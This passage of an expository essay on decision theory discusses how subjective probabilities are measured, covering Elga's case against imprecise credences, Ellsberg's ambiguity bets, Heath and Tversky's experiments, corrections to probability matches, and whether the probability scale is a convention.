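Refusing both bets is worse than accepting both, whatever happens. With a single credence p, you would never refuse both. Bet A is worth 15 − 25p dollars, which is positive when p is below 0.6, and Bet B is worth 25p − 10 dollars, which is positive when p is above 0.4. Every credence satisfies at least one of these conditions.

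If your credence ranges from 0.10 to 0.80, Bet A is worth anything from −$5 to $12.50, and Bet B anything from −$7.50 to $10. It seems natural that you may accept or refuse each bet. But then you may refuse both and give up a certain $5, which Elga considers plainly irrational.

The example also works for a narrower range if the bets are changed. The diplomat could be offered one bet that loses $65 if there is war and wins $35 if there isn't, and another that wins $70 if there is war and loses $30 if there isn't. Taking both guarantees her $5. The first is attractive only if the probability of war is below 0.35, and the second only if it is above 0.30. Her range extends above 0.35 and below 0.30, so neither bet is attractive across her whole range.

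Elga considers several rules that would prevent her from refusing both, and finds fault with each:

- She could bet as if her credence were the midpoint of her range. With a range from 0.10 to 0.80, she would then value a $100 ticket on the event at exactly $45. If the evidence is too thin to justify a credence of exactly 0.45, it is hard to see how it could justify a price of exactly $45.
- Her range could narrow whenever she acts on it. But then putting on a raincoat would make her more confident of rain, although she had learned nothing about the weather.
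- She could plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A, or judge the two refusals together as an irrational sequence. But once she has refused Bet A, Bet B offers exactly what it would have offered on its own. If she cares only about money, Elga argues, she can't be required to accept it in one case and free to refuse it in the other.

Elga also rejected a rule that tells her to choose the option whose lowest expected value, over the whole range, is highest. He wrongly wrote that it could allow her to refuse both bets. Suppose her range is 0.10 to 0.80 and she thinks ahead. If she refuses Bet A, she will also refuse Bet B, whose expected value could be as low as −$7.50, and end up with nothing. If she accepts Bet A, she will also accept Bet B, because the two together guarantee her $5, while the expected value of Bet A alone could be as low as −$5. So she accepts both. Elga (2012), in *Errata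 for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, conceded that his argument doesn't rule out this rule, and credited Teddy Seidenfeld, Nils-Eric Sahlin and Paul Weirich with making this point. He added that the rule sometimes requires people to pay to avoid relevant information. It also sets exact prices, since she would pay at most $10 for the $100 ticket, so his complaint about the midpoint rule seems to apply here too.

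Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also argues that Elga failed to establish his conclusion. Sud (2013), in *A forward looking decision rule for imprecise credences*, offers another rule that gives the right answer about the two bets, but constructs a more elaborate series of choices that is harder for imprecise credences to handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes later decision theories by Susanna Rinard and Sarah Moss. Seamus Bradley argued in 2019 that these theories and Sud's rule all have difficulty with a version of Ellsberg's bets.

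Bradley and Katie Steele reject Elga's premise. They think a rule may permit someone to refuse both bets, and they point out that his argument, if it worked, would also show that no two goods are ever incomparable. The philosopher Isaac Levi had already accepted in the 1980s that someone may refuse both bets, because he thought a person needn't evaluate separate choices by the same probabilities.

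Refusing both bets looks like a mistake when one knows that both are coming, and nobody has found a rule for imprecise credences without awkward results. But Elga's conclusion is about perfectly rational people. If the diplomat can't rank war against 30 sectors, an interviewer who writes down 0.32 has described her wrongly, even if she would make better decisions with a single number. Elga also doesn't say which number she should have, and he allows that several precise credences may be reasonable on the same evidence.

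### Splitting the event and reconciling the answers

A person who finds an event hard to judge directly can often judge parts of it more easily. Lindley and colleagues give the example of someone who puts the probability of a major energy crisis in the United States within ten years at 0.7. She also thinks there is an even chance that someone will develop effective new methods of using solar energy. She gives a crisis a probability of 0.5 if that happens and 0.8 if it doesn't. Her answers about solar energy imply that the probability of a crisis is

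0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.65

which conflicts with her direct answer of 0.7. Lindley and colleagues compare her to a surveyor whose measured angles and distances don't quite fit together, and who adjusts them until they do. They choose the probabilities that obey the axioms and have the smallest total squared difference from her answers.

The adjustment here is a weighted average. If her three judgements about a crisis have independent errors of the same typical size, and the even chance is exact, then 0.65 has half the variance of her direct answer, because it averages two judgements. It therefore gets twice the weight, and the result is (0.7 + 2 × 0.65)/3, or about 0.67. In theory this is three times as precise as her direct answer, where precision means one divided by the variance. But she probably had many of the same considerations in mind each time. If the errors have a correlation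 of 0.5, the result is only 1.5 times as precise as her direct answer.

The same method works on probabilities that should add up to 1. One man divided the possible causes of his own death into five categories, and his probabilities added up to 0.83. The simplest correction adds 0.034 to each. If we assume that people make larger errors near 1/2 than near 0 or 1, the corrections range from 0.01 to 0.06. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (2024) addresses the same problem for estimates from one or more experts. It discusses an earlier proposal to measure adjustments by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, under which a change from 0.01 to 0.02 is larger than one from 0.50 to 0.51.

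When an expert's probabilities for an event and its opposite don't add up to 1, the best way to correct them depends on whose probability one is trying to find. In one of Lindley and colleagues' examples, an expert gives an event a probability of 0.6 and its opposite 0.3, and the best estimate of her own credence in the event is 0.65. But an investigator who began with no view either way, and who trusts her judgement enough, should then have a credence of 0.77. The investigator's credence may be more useful for a decision, but it isn't a measurement of the expert's belief.

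Even the 0.65 is a measurement only if her two answers reflected a definite credence she already had. If Suppes is right that people construct their beliefs when asked, reconciling the answers continues that construction. That may be fine, since she can look at the result and decide whether to accept it. Lindley had made a similar recommendation in 1974, that someone who needs one probability should also assess some related ones, check whether they are consistent, and revise them if they aren't.

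Splitting an event doesn't always narrow a range. Suppose the diplomat matches the collapse of a border treaty to exactly 40 sectors out of 100. If she can only put the probability of war between 0.5 and 0.7 with a collapse and between 0.1 and 0.2 without one, the overall range is 0.26 to 0.40, hardly better than before. If she can narrow those ranges to 0.55 to 0.60 and 0.15 to 0.20, the overall range shrinks to 0.31 to 0.36. So the method helps if the parts are easier for her to compare with the wheel than the whole event is.

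### Very small probabilities

A wheel with 100 sectors is almost useless for an event with a probability of about one in a million. The event is less likely than a single sector, so its lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 0.01, about 10,000 times the event's probability.

Compound devices can measure much smaller degrees of belief. Twenty heads in a row has a probability of 1/2²⁰, or 1 in 1,048,576. The probability that a chosen sector of a ten-sector wheel comes up six times in a row is exactly one in a million. Each extra toss halves the probability, so if someone finds an event less likely than 19 heads in a row but more likely than 20, her credence is between about one and two in a million. She can narrow this range by comparing the event with a set of sequences. For example, the probability of getting any one of three chosen sequences of 21 tosses is about 1.4 in a million.

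Twenty heads in a row is an easy standard to picture, but a slight suspicion about the coin can make it inaccurate. If the person being interviewed thinks there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the coin has two heads, her credence in twenty heads is a little over 1 in 10,000, about a hundred times what the interviewer assumes. A mixed sequence of heads and tails, written down in advance, is a safer standard because a two-headed coin can't produce it.

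Rare events are still hard to judge with mixed sequences. People can see that 30 sectors of a wheel are more than 25, but few have any feeling for the difference between 17 heads in a row and 20, although the first is eight times as likely. Splitting a rare event into steps that are each easier to judge is therefore often more promising than matching it directly to a sequence.

Lindley and colleagues suggest measuring errors in log-odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), because people judge probabilities near 0 or 1 more precisely in absolute terms. An error of up to 0.5 in log-odds in either direction could put a credence of 0.5 anywhere from 0.38 to 0.62, and a credence of one in a million anywhere from 0.6 to 1.6 in a million. The second range is tiny in absolute terms, but it matters to an insurer covering a billion-dollar loss, because the expected cost could be anywhere from about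 $600 to $1,650.

Splitting a rare event can also introduce a much larger error. Suppose a disaster requires two safety valves to fail, and an engineer's credence in each failure is 1 in 1,000. If the failures are independent, the probability of a disaster is 1 in a million. But if the same frost would disable both valves, the probability could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Her credences in the two failures are consistent with any probability of disaster from 0 to 1 in 1,000, so she also has to judge how likely the second valve is to fail if the first one does.

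## Why people often bet differently on wheels and on other events

Matching assumes that someone who thinks an event is exactly as likely as the wheel stopping in a set of sectors has no preference between betting on one or the other. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961), the American economist Daniel Ellsberg described simple bets in which many people do have a preference.

### Ellsberg's urns

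One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. A second urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, in an unknown proportion. You win $100 if a ball drawn at random has the colour you bet on. With either urn, most people don't mind whether they bet on red or black. But most prefer the known urn to the unknown one, both for a bet on red and for a bet on black. A small minority prefer the unknown urn for both bets.

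If people prefer to bet on the events they find more likely, then the majority find red more likely from the known urn than from the unknown one, and they also find black more likely from the known urn. These judgments contradict each other, because black is the same event as "not red", so if red is more likely from the known urn, black must be less likely from it.

On a wheel, the conflict shows up as credences that don't add up to 1. Suppose a woman is indifferent between betting on red from the unknown urn and betting on 42 of the wheel's 100 sectors, and likewise for black. Reading her credences off the wheel would give 0.42 for each colour, a total of 0.84, although the ball is certain to be red or black. If her credences are additive, the reading is wrong for at least one colour, and since she treats the colours alike, it is wrong for both.

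Ellsberg collected these answers informally, but *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) reports that many later experiments confirmed the pattern. Ellsberg also found that people were only somewhat less reluctant to bet on the unknown urn when they imagined having drawn one red and one black ball from it.

Ellsberg's other case uses a single urn with 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. The last column of the table gives matches that would fit the usual choices.

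| Bet | Number of winning balls | Possible match |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 30 | 0.33 |
| Black | 0 to 60 | 0.27 |
| Red or yellow | 30 to 90 | 0.60 |
| Black or yellow | 60 | 0.67 |

People very often prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer betting on "black or yellow" to betting on "red or yellow". The second comparison adds yellow to both sides of the first. Yellow can't happen together with red or with black, so qualitative additivity, which all probabilities satisfy, requires the order to stay the same. No probabilities can therefore fit these choices.

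The reversal is appealing because adding yellow to black produces a bet with exactly 60 winning balls, whereas adding it to red makes the number of winning balls unknown. Ellsberg attributed this to ambiguity, which depends on how much information a person has, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. Ambiguity is close to what Keynes called the weight of the evidence. A wheel isn't supposed to measure ambiguity, but here ambiguity affects which bet on the wheel a person judges equal to a bet on the urn.

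### Whether the choices are a mistake

There are three main explanations. The woman may have made a mistake. She may have a credence of 0.5 in each colour but dislike betting on an urn she knows little about. Or her beliefs may not be additive, as theories of belief functions allow.

Someone who breaks Savage's axioms by mistake should want to correct her choices once she sees the conflict. Ellsberg tested this on some of the best-known economists and statisticians of the time. Gerard Debreu and Paul Samuelson kept to the axioms. Howard Raiffa tended to break them and felt guilty about it, while Jacob Marschak broke them cheerfully. Some who broke the axioms wanted to keep their choices after thinking them over, including Savage himself when Ellsberg last asked him. This is a small and unusual group, but carelessness probably doesn't explain Savage's answer.

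There is a better argument that the choices are a mistake. Ellsberg mentions that Raiffa's students could toss a coin to decide which colour to bet on. If a share q of the unknown urn is red, a person who bets on red after heads and on black after tails wins with probability

q/2 + (1 − q)/2 = 1/2

whatever q is. So the unknown urn can offer exactly the same chance as the known one. Yet whichever way the coin lands, the woman is left with a bet that she considers worth only 42 sectors.

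Her matches can also leave her worse off. Suppose she holds two tickets for the same prize, one on red and one on black, so she is certain to win. She should be willing to swap the red ticket for 43 sectors of the wheel, and the black ticket for another 43. She would then have exchanged a certain prize for an 86 per cent chance of it. She can avoid this by considering the two swaps together, but then the value of a ticket to her depends on what else she holds.

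Lindley argued against such choices at the 1974 meeting where Tversky and Suppes presented their papers. In his version, the balls are red or green, and someone draws one from each urn, so there are four possible results.

| Bet | Known red, unknown red | Known red, unknown green | Known green, unknown red | Known green, unknown green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red from known urn | Win | Win | | |
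| Red from unknown urn | Win | | Win | |
| Green from known urn | | | Win | Win |
| Green from unknown urn | | Win | | Win |

Lindley argued that when someone compares a bet on red from the known urn with a bet on red from the unknown urn, only the cases where the urns yield different colours can matter, because otherwise both bets win or both lose. Someone who prefers the known urn for red must therefore prefer winning on "known red, unknown green" to winning on "known green, unknown red". Preferring the known urn for green implies the opposite. Lindley thought this exposed the fallacy of preferring the known urn for both colours, and that a person who still denied it "could just as well give me money".

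The derivation is valid, but it relies on the rule that a person choosing between two bets should ignore the columns in which they agree. Savage called this rule the sure-thing principle, and for bets with a single prize it amounts to qualitative additivity. Someone who stands by her choices in the three-colour case has already rejected it. She can be indifferent between winning in one middle column and winning in the other, and still prefer the known urn in both full bets. So Lindley showed that keeping these preferences means giving up the sure-thing principle, and she may be willing to do that.

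In his written reply, Tversky agreed that the choices violate the axioms if the person cares only about the money. But he suggested that losing on the unknown urn may feel worse, because the person may blame that loss on a bad decision, whereas they would put a loss on the known urn down to bad luck. If so, the bets have different outcomes, and preferring one of them does not violate the axioms.

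We can calculate how much worse losing on the unknown urn would have to feel than losing on the wheel. Let winning be worth 1, losing on the wheel 0, and losing on the urn −d. With a credence of 0.5, a bet on red is worth (1 − d)/2, which equals 0.42 when d is 0.16. So a woman with additive credences of 0.5 in each colour will match both colours to 42 sectors if the blame for losing is as bad as giving up 16 per cent of the prize's value. Tversky was uneasy about how easily this explanation worked. He asked whether it was reasonable to feel differently about the two losses, and complained that decision theorists are eager to tell people how to act but say little about how they should feel.

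Risk aversion is a more familiar explanation. The standard objection is that a single bet on either urn gives an even chance of $100 to someone with a credence of 0.5 in each colour. Whelan (2025), in *Ambiguity and the Variance of Gambles*, questions this objection for appealing to Savage's theory. Risk aversion certainly matters over a series of bets. Suppose someone bets on red ten times, with the ball replaced after each draw. The number of wins has a standard deviation of 1.6 with the known urn but about 3.2 with the unknown one, if every proportion is equally likely. People used to avoiding more variable series might avoid the unknown urn even for a single draw.

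### When people prefer their own judgement

Heath and Tversky developed the idea about blame into a broader theory. In a field a person knows well, she can take credit for winning and put a loss down to bad luck. In a field she doesn't know, a win looks like luck and a loss like ignorance. On a wheel, both are luck. Suppose credit adds g to the value of winning and blame takes d from the value of losing. She will then match an event in which her credence is p to a share of

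p(1 + g) − (1 − p)d

and her matches for the event and its opposite will add up to 1 + g − d. The sum is below 1 when blame outweighs credit, as with the unknown urn, and above 1 when credit outweighs blame. So people should sometimes prefer an uncertain event to the wheel, which is the reverse of Ellsberg's pattern.

In their first experiment, 55 students answered 30 four-choice general-knowledge questions and said how confident they were in each answer. They then chose between betting on the answer and drawing a numbered chip from a bag, with a chance of winning equal to their stated confidence. Twenty-six of the students played for money. The table shows how often the students preferred to bet on their answer.

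| Stated confidence | Students playing for money | Other students |
|---|---|---|
| 25 to 50% | 29% | 22% |
| Between 50 and 75% | 42% | 43% |
| 75 to 100% | 55% | 69% |

If people simply disliked ambiguity, they would always prefer the bag, because its chances are exact and their confidence is only a judgement. Heath and Tversky also repeated the experiment with slightly different chances in the bag. When students were 75 per cent sure of an answer, they bet on it 70 per cent of the time, even though the bag offered a 6 per cent better chance.

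High confidence and knowledge go together in these questions. To separate them, 108 students in another experiment made predictions that would probably be wrong even if they knew the subject, such as which film would win the Oscar for best picture. When students gave their prediction a probability below one half, they preferred it to the matching chance bet 61 per cent of the time if they felt knowledgeable and 36 per cent if they didn't.

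Heath and Tversky then recruited 23 students who knew a lot about either football or politics and little about the other. Each student ranked sets of three bets with the same stated probability, one on a prediction in the strong subject, one on a prediction in the weak subject and one on chance. On average, students preferred bets on their strong subject (mean rank 1.64) to bets on chance (2.12) or on their weak subject (2.23). But the bets on the strong subject would have won least often, 60 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent for the weak subject and 69 per cent for chance.

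These experiments take the students' stated probabilities to be their credences. Perhaps the students were even more confident in their strong subject than they said, in which case betting on it was consistent with their beliefs. Heath and Tversky reply that the students were overconfident in that subject, but this shows only that their stated probabilities were too high compared with the facts. Their credences could have been higher still.

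Their last experiment avoids the problem by not asking for probabilities. Sixty-eight Stanford students set prices for bets that paid $15, with opposite bets going to different students. The median prices were $7.50 for a bet that more than 85 per cent of Stanford undergraduates received campus housing, and $10 for a bet that they didn't. Holding both bets would guarantee $15, but their median prices add up to $17.50. For similar bets about the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, the medians were $3 and $7. Nobody priced both sides of a bet, so no individual was inconsistent. But no single set of probabilities explains why both Stanford bets were priced higher than the matching Las Vegas bets.

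A sales manager may match events in her own market to too many sectors of the wheel and events in an unfamiliar market to too few, so an interviewer can't correct for Ellsberg's pattern by adding back a fixed amount.

### Separating belief from attitude

The verbal version of matching, in which people say only which event is more likely, can help decide between the explanations. If the woman says that red from the unknown urn is as likely as half the wheel but still matches the bets at 0.42, the difference comes from her attitude to betting. Heath and Tversky point out that people's preference for betting on the known urn in Ellsberg's problem doesn't prove that they think it more likely to produce the right colour.

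They report an unpublished study in which Parayre and Kahneman made this comparison. One group judged likelihood on a scale that used lengths instead of numbers, and another chose between bets that paid $100. The rest of each group saw no difference.

| Known share of winning balls | Unknown share | Judged more likely (known, unknown) | Preferred as a bet (known, unknown) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 to 10% | 28%, 47% | 12%, 74% |
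| 50% | 0 to 100% | 38%, 22% | 60%, 26% |
| 90% | 80 to 100% | 50%, 21% | 50%, 34% |

The choices in the top row were between 7.5 per cent and a range of 0 to 15 per cent. In the middle row, people clearly preferred to bet on the known box, but the difference in judged likelihood was not statistically significant. This supports an explanation based on attitude, but only weakly, because just 72 people judged likelihood. In the other two rows, people preferred the box they judged more likely to produce a winning ball, which was the unknown box when the chance was small and the known box when it was large.

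Later studies with stronger designs found a similar tendency to treat uncertain events as closer to fifty-fifty than they were. *Ambiguity attitudes in a large representative sample* used matching probabilities and found both this tendency and a separate dislike of ambiguity. *Testing Ambiguity Models through the Measurement of Probabilities for Gains and Losses* (Baillon and Bleichrodt, 2015) used movements of stock indices and found that people avoided ambiguity when a gain was likely but sought it when a gain was unlikely.

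People tend to match unlikely events to too many sectors, and blame alone can't explain this. With d at 0.16 and no credit for winning, someone with a credence of 0.1 would value the bet at 0.1 − 0.9 × 0.16 = −0.044, so they wouldn't match the event to even one sector.

People's choices probably lean towards fifty-fifty partly because of their beliefs. Henkel, in *Experimental Evidence on the Relationship between Perceived Ambiguity and Likelihood Insensitivity*, varied how ambiguous the events were and measured how hard people found it to give each event a single probability. That difficulty explained much of why their choices responded too little to likelihood. If a person's credence in red is imprecise, ranging from 0.42 to 0.58, and she always goes by the lowest value in her range, she will match a bet on either colour to a 0.42 chance on the wheel. Her matches show the bottom of her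 range, so it would be wrong to say that she has a credence of 0.5 and dislikes the urn.

### How the questions affect the answers

Some failures come from how the questions are asked rather than from the events. For uncertain quantities, *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* found that fixing the quantity and varying the wheel gave slightly more accurate and precise results than fixing the wheel and varying the quantity, with fewer answers in an impossible order. The first method was also slightly faster, and most participants preferred it. Ellsberg's problem affects both methods, because both ask people to compare an uncertain event with a wheel.

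Budescu, Wu and Abbas (2011), in *Does probability weighting matter in probability elicitation?*, examine people's tendency to distort probabilities when making choices. If the distortion is the same for the event and the wheel, it cancels out in matching. But suppose the woman treats a half chance on the wheel as 0.45 and an equally likely draw from the unknown urn as 0.39. If she also treats a 42 per cent chance on the wheel as 0.39, she will match the draw to 42 sectors instead of 50.

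Scoring rules have a similar limitation. *Estimating Subjective Probabilities* (Andersen, Fountain and colleagues, 2010) discusses a correction that Theo Offerman and colleagues published in 2009. Researchers first ask people to report probabilities they know, under the same scoring rule, and record how the reports differ from the true values. If someone reports 0.60 when the known probability is 0.70, a report of 0.60 for a real event is corrected to 0.70. The distortions can be large. In one test with known probabilities from 0.05 to 1, people reported exactly one half in 15.3 per cent of cases, when they should have done so in 5 per cent.

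Offerman and colleagues found that their corrections reduced failures of additivity but did not remove them, as one would expect if Ellsberg's effect is real. To correct a report, they find the known probability that produces the same report as the event, much as an interviewer finds the share of a wheel that matches the event. This removes distortions that known and unknown chances share, but leaves any difference in how people treat the two.

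Andersen and colleagues estimated 140 people's attitudes to risk from lotteries with known chances, then used the estimates to adjust the probabilities those people reported. The adjusted probabilities were very different from those calculated by assuming that people are indifferent to risk. But Andersen and colleagues assumed that people choose as if every event had a probability, which rules out Ellsberg's pattern.

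A scoring rule can even hide the pattern. Take the diplomat whose credence in war ranges from 0.25 to 0.40, and suppose she goes by the worst case. On a wheel, she matches war to 0.25 and peace to 0.60, which add up to 0.85. Now let the quadratic scoring rule determine her chance of a prize. If she reports r for war, her overall chance for a credence of p is

1 − r² + p(2r − 1)

When r is below one half, the worst case is p = 0.40, so her best report is 0.40. The same reasoning gives 0.60 for peace. Her two reports add up to 1, although she has no single credence. In 2025 Coutts and colleagues, in *Belief Elicitation under Ambiguity*, registered an experiment to test whether people's attitudes to ambiguity shift their reports under such a rule in the direction theory predicts.

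Even with well-designed rewards, the form of the question may influence people's answers. Zihlmann (2026), in *Compressed Beliefs*, found that reported beliefs depended on a default suggested by the question's design, although the default carried no information about the event. The effect appeared in laboratory experiments, sports betting and official surveys of expected inflation. If the starting size of the orange sector has a similar effect, that is another reason to approach the matching size from both above and below.

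People also misjudge probabilities on compound devices. Fischhoff (1985), in *Judging Unlikely Conjunctions*, asked people for the probability that three spinners would all stop on black. The correct answer was 0.125, 0.016 or 0.002, depending on the spinners. Fewer than half of the participants consistently gave an answer no larger than the probability of black on the least likely spinner alone, and the group greatly overestimated the chance of three blacks. Anyone who uses several spins to measure a very small credence should therefore check that the person judges the combined probability of the spins correctly.

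### Correcting the matches

One way to correct for a person's attitude to uncertainty is to match both an event and its opposite to chances on a wheel. Suppose a shopkeeper matches the council approving the bridge to a chance of 0.32, and the council rejecting or postponing it to a chance of 0.52. These add up to 0.84, which is 0.16 less than 1. If his dislike of betting on the council lowers both matches equally, each is 0.08 too low, and his credence in approval is 0.40.

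The table applies this correction to all three outcomes, along with another that allows for the pull towards fifty-fifty.

| Outcome | Match | Match for its opposite | Credence if both are equally low | Credence with the fuller correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | 0.32 | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Rejection | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Postponement | 0.21 | 0.63 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Total | 0.91 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 1.00 |

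The equal correction makes each event and its opposite add up to 1, but the three outcomes then add up to 1.15. The fuller correction assumes that

match = a + b × credence

where b is how strongly his matches respond to his credences. It works in three steps:

1. Average his matches for the three outcomes. His credences must average 1/3, whatever they are, so the average match of 0.303 equals a + b/3.
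2. Average his matches for the three opposites. His credences in these must average 2/3, so the average match of 0.537 equals a + 2b/3.
3. Subtract to get b = 0.70, which gives a = 0.07. His credence in approval is then (0.32 − 0.07)/0.70, or about 0.36.

In *Belief hedges*, Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) measure attitudes to ambiguity by making unknown credences cancel out in this way. This doesn't require the straight-line formula, though recovering individual credences does require something like it.

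The formula may fail near 0 and 1, and it assumes that the shopkeeper has the same attitude to all three outcomes. If he feels expert about approvals and ignorant about postponements, a and b will differ between them. This assumption can be partly checked, because adding the match for each outcome to the match for its opposite should give the same total for all three outcomes, as it does here (0.84). Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, tested a related method that needs three measurements. They used temperatures in Rotterdam and New York, and found that the corrected beliefs agreed well with how often the events occurred. That agreement is encouraging, but it doesn't prove that the method recovered what each person believed.

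The correction also assumes that the shopkeeper's credences are additive, so it can't show that they are. *Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets* (Schmidt 2019) offers a method that doesn't require a single credence. A person divides her stake between an event and its opposite at various odds. If she has a single credence and no special attitude to uncertainty, she puts everything on one side except at the odds where the two bets are equally good. If her credence in red ranges from 0.42 to 0.58 and she goes by the worst case, then at all odds that would be fair for a credence in that range, she will divide her stake so that she gets the same amount whichever colour comes up.

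Someone who matches red and black each to a 0.42 chance on the wheel may have a credence of 0.5 in each colour and dislike betting on the urn, or may have a credence that ranges from 0.42 to 0.58. To help tell which, the interviewer can ask, without offering a bet, which is more likely, red or the pointer stopping in one of 45 of the wheel's 100 sectors. A person with a credence of 0.5 should say red, while a person with the range may have no answer.

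## How far the probability scale is a convention

One reason for calling subjective probabilities arbitrary is that people chose the scale from 0 to 1, so a credence of 0.36 may reflect the scale as much as the person. (Whether two people may hold different beliefs on the same evidence is a separate question.) Elliott quotes three philosophers, David Builes, Sophie Horowitz and Miriam Schoenfield, who partly agree. They deny that there is anything "0.69-ish" about a person's confidence, and add that 69 or 732.6 would do just as well if the system had the right structure, but it is difficult to say what that structure is.

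### Other numbers for the same beliefs

In the bridge example, the woman matched approval to 36 of the wheel's 100 sectors and rejection to 44, which left 20 for a postponement. We could replace each of her probabilities p with p², or with the odds, p/(1 − p).

| Event | Probability | Square | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postponement | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Approval | 0.36 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Rejection | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.79 |
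| Approval or rejection | 0.80 | 0.64 | 4 |

All three columns rank the events the same way. The squares don't add up, since 0.13 and 0.19 make 0.32 rather than 0.64, but they combine by another rule. If two events can't both happen and their squares are x and y, the number for "one or the other" is

(√x + √y)²

which here is (0.36 + 0.44)², or 0.64. For odds, the rule is (x + y + 2xy)/(1 − xy), which gives 4.

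Neither column loses any information, because we can always convert the numbers back. Odds are more convenient for some purposes. Drawing a red ball from the urn in an earlier example multiplied the odds by nine, whereas its effect on the probability depended on the starting probability. But a certain event has no finite odds. Ibeling and colleagues cite a standard work on measurement in which David Krantz and others call the choice of numbers "a matter of convention", made for ease of calculation.

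We have the same freedom with length. Elliott invents a scale, the schmetre, on which a rod n metres long measures 2ⁿ. One metre is 2 schmetres, two metres are 4 and four metres are 16, so laying rods end to end multiplies their numbers. A four-metre rod is still twice as long as a two-metre rod, although 16 isn't twice 4. We call this relation doubling because we chose a scale on which laying rods end to end adds their numbers.

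We could even join rods differently, by putting them at right angles and measuring the distance between their free ends. Rods of 3 and 4 metres would then make 5 metres, and the squares of the ordinary lengths would add. Elliott requires the way of joining to be natural, because otherwise we could assign almost any numbers and then invent an operation to suit them. Joining exclusive events by "or" meets this requirement, since people do it without thinking of numbers.

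If the numbers for mutually exclusive events must add, we can choose only the size of the unit. Equal sectors of a wheel must get equal numbers, so if one sector gets u, then k sectors get ku. On a wheel with 100 sectors, setting u at 0.01 gives probabilities and setting it at 1 gives percentages. Probabilities are easier to use for independent events because we can multiply them directly. If two such events have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.5, both happen with probability 0.15. With percentages, we would have to multiply 30 by 50 and then divide by 100. A certain event counts as independent of itself, so if we want to multiply without this correction, its number must equal its own square. That number must be 1, since 0 belongs to the impossible event.

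### What renumbering can't change

Whether an additive scale fits a person's judgements depends on the judgements, not on convention. Anyone can number a finite ranking from the bottom up, but the numbers may not add. No additive scale fits the five-outcome ranking that Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg found. Switching to squares combined by the rule above wouldn't help, because if they fitted the ranking, their square roots would be probabilities that fitted it too.

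Renumbering also cannot produce an additive scale that fits someone who sincerely judges red and black from Ellsberg's unknown urn each exactly as likely as 42 of the wheel's 100 sectors. The two colours are equally likely and one of them must be drawn, so any additive scale gives each colour half the total, but it gives 42 sectors less than half. So when an additive scale does fit someone's judgements, we learn something about those judgements, because they might not have fitted any such scale.

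### What "twice as likely" means

In the three-runner race, A is 2.25 times as likely to win as C on one set of probabilities and 1.6 times as likely on the other. Both sets fit the same ranking, which is compatible with any ratio above 1.

With a wheel, "twice as likely" can be defined using only comparisons. A person finds rain twice as likely as a strike if she finds rain exactly as likely as the wheel stopping in either of two equal sectors, and the strike exactly as likely as it stopping in one of them. More generally, she finds A twice as likely as B if she finds A exactly as likely as "one or other of two exclusive events", each of which she finds exactly as likely as B. On the scale of squares, the ratio of the two numbers would be four to one, but her judgements would be the same.

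Ibeling and colleagues support this reading. They treat "is A twice as likely as B?" as a question about sums, and they show that comparisons alone are enough for all reasoning about sums of probabilities if one may temporarily add extra events, which a wheel can supply.

Someone who has never considered a wheel may already compare enough other events to fix numbers for her credences. Suppose she is sure that exactly one of four applicants will get a job. She finds Ann as likely to get it as the other three together, Ben as likely as Carl and Dora together, and Carl as likely as Dora. If her judgements are additive, her credences must be 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8, so she finds Ann twice as likely as Ben. Elliott gives a general condition of this kind, in which each event gets its number from being one of the equally likely parts of a larger event.

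Conditional judgements can also determine an exact probability. In an example from Ibeling and colleagues, a person judges "A and B" to be exactly as likely as not, and A given B to be exactly as likely as B. The probability of "A and B" is then the square of the probability of B, so B has probability 1/√2, about 0.71. A wheel divided into equal sectors cannot match this probability exactly.

But suppose she has only her ranking of the three runners. Lindley would say that she has a definite credence if she would want to match the runners to a wheel once she knew how. That is plausible if the wheel brings out an opinion she already holds. But if she makes up her mind only when she sees the wheel, as Suppes thought people often do, then beforehand she found A more likely than C, but not by any definite ratio, such as two or three to one.

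### Beliefs alone, or beliefs and desires

Elliott divides accounts of what the numbers mean into two families. Epistemic accounts use only relations among a person's beliefs, such as finding one event more likely than another. The definition of "twice as likely" by sectors is an account of this kind. Decision-theoretic accounts use the way beliefs and desires together produce preferences. In Ramsey's method, for example, a person considers rain twice as likely as a strike if a ticket that wins a prize on rain adds twice as much value for her as a ticket that wins the same prize on a strike.

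More than one set of probabilities often fits the same ranking of events, so epistemic accounts have to add something to the ranking. One proposal adds judgements about which events are independent. These judgements sometimes distinguish between sets of probabilities that produce the same ranking, but they don't help someone who has considered only whether it will rain.

Suppes and Mario Zanotti instead let a person count an event more than once and compare the totals she expects. For example, she might expect the same score from a game that gives one point for rain as from one that gives two points for a strike, which would make rain twice as likely as a strike. They proved that a ranking fits exactly one set of probabilities if and only if it can be extended to comparisons of this kind that obey five simple axioms. Elliott finds the comparisons hard to interpret. It makes sense to estimate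 the number of heads in five tosses, but it is less clear what it means to count "most roses are red" five times. Treating the counts as points in a game would give them a meaning, but the person would then be doing something very close to comparing bets.

People who make logical mistakes are also a problem for epistemic accounts. If one event can't happen without another, no set of probabilities makes the first more likely than the second. Yet most of the people in Fischhoff's spinner experiment ranked events that way at least once. If measuring credences requires a ranking that fits some set of probabilities, these people have no measurable credences, even though they are clearly much more confident of some things than of others. Elliott tries to loosen the requirement by making the numbers add only for pairs of events that the person regards as incompatible. But he admits that this achieves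 little, because the full requirement returns as soon as she ranks the impossible event at the bottom.

The wheel does better here because, if her judgements about the sectors are consistent, she can match each event to a sector separately. A mistake about one event then doesn't prevent her from assigning numbers to the others.

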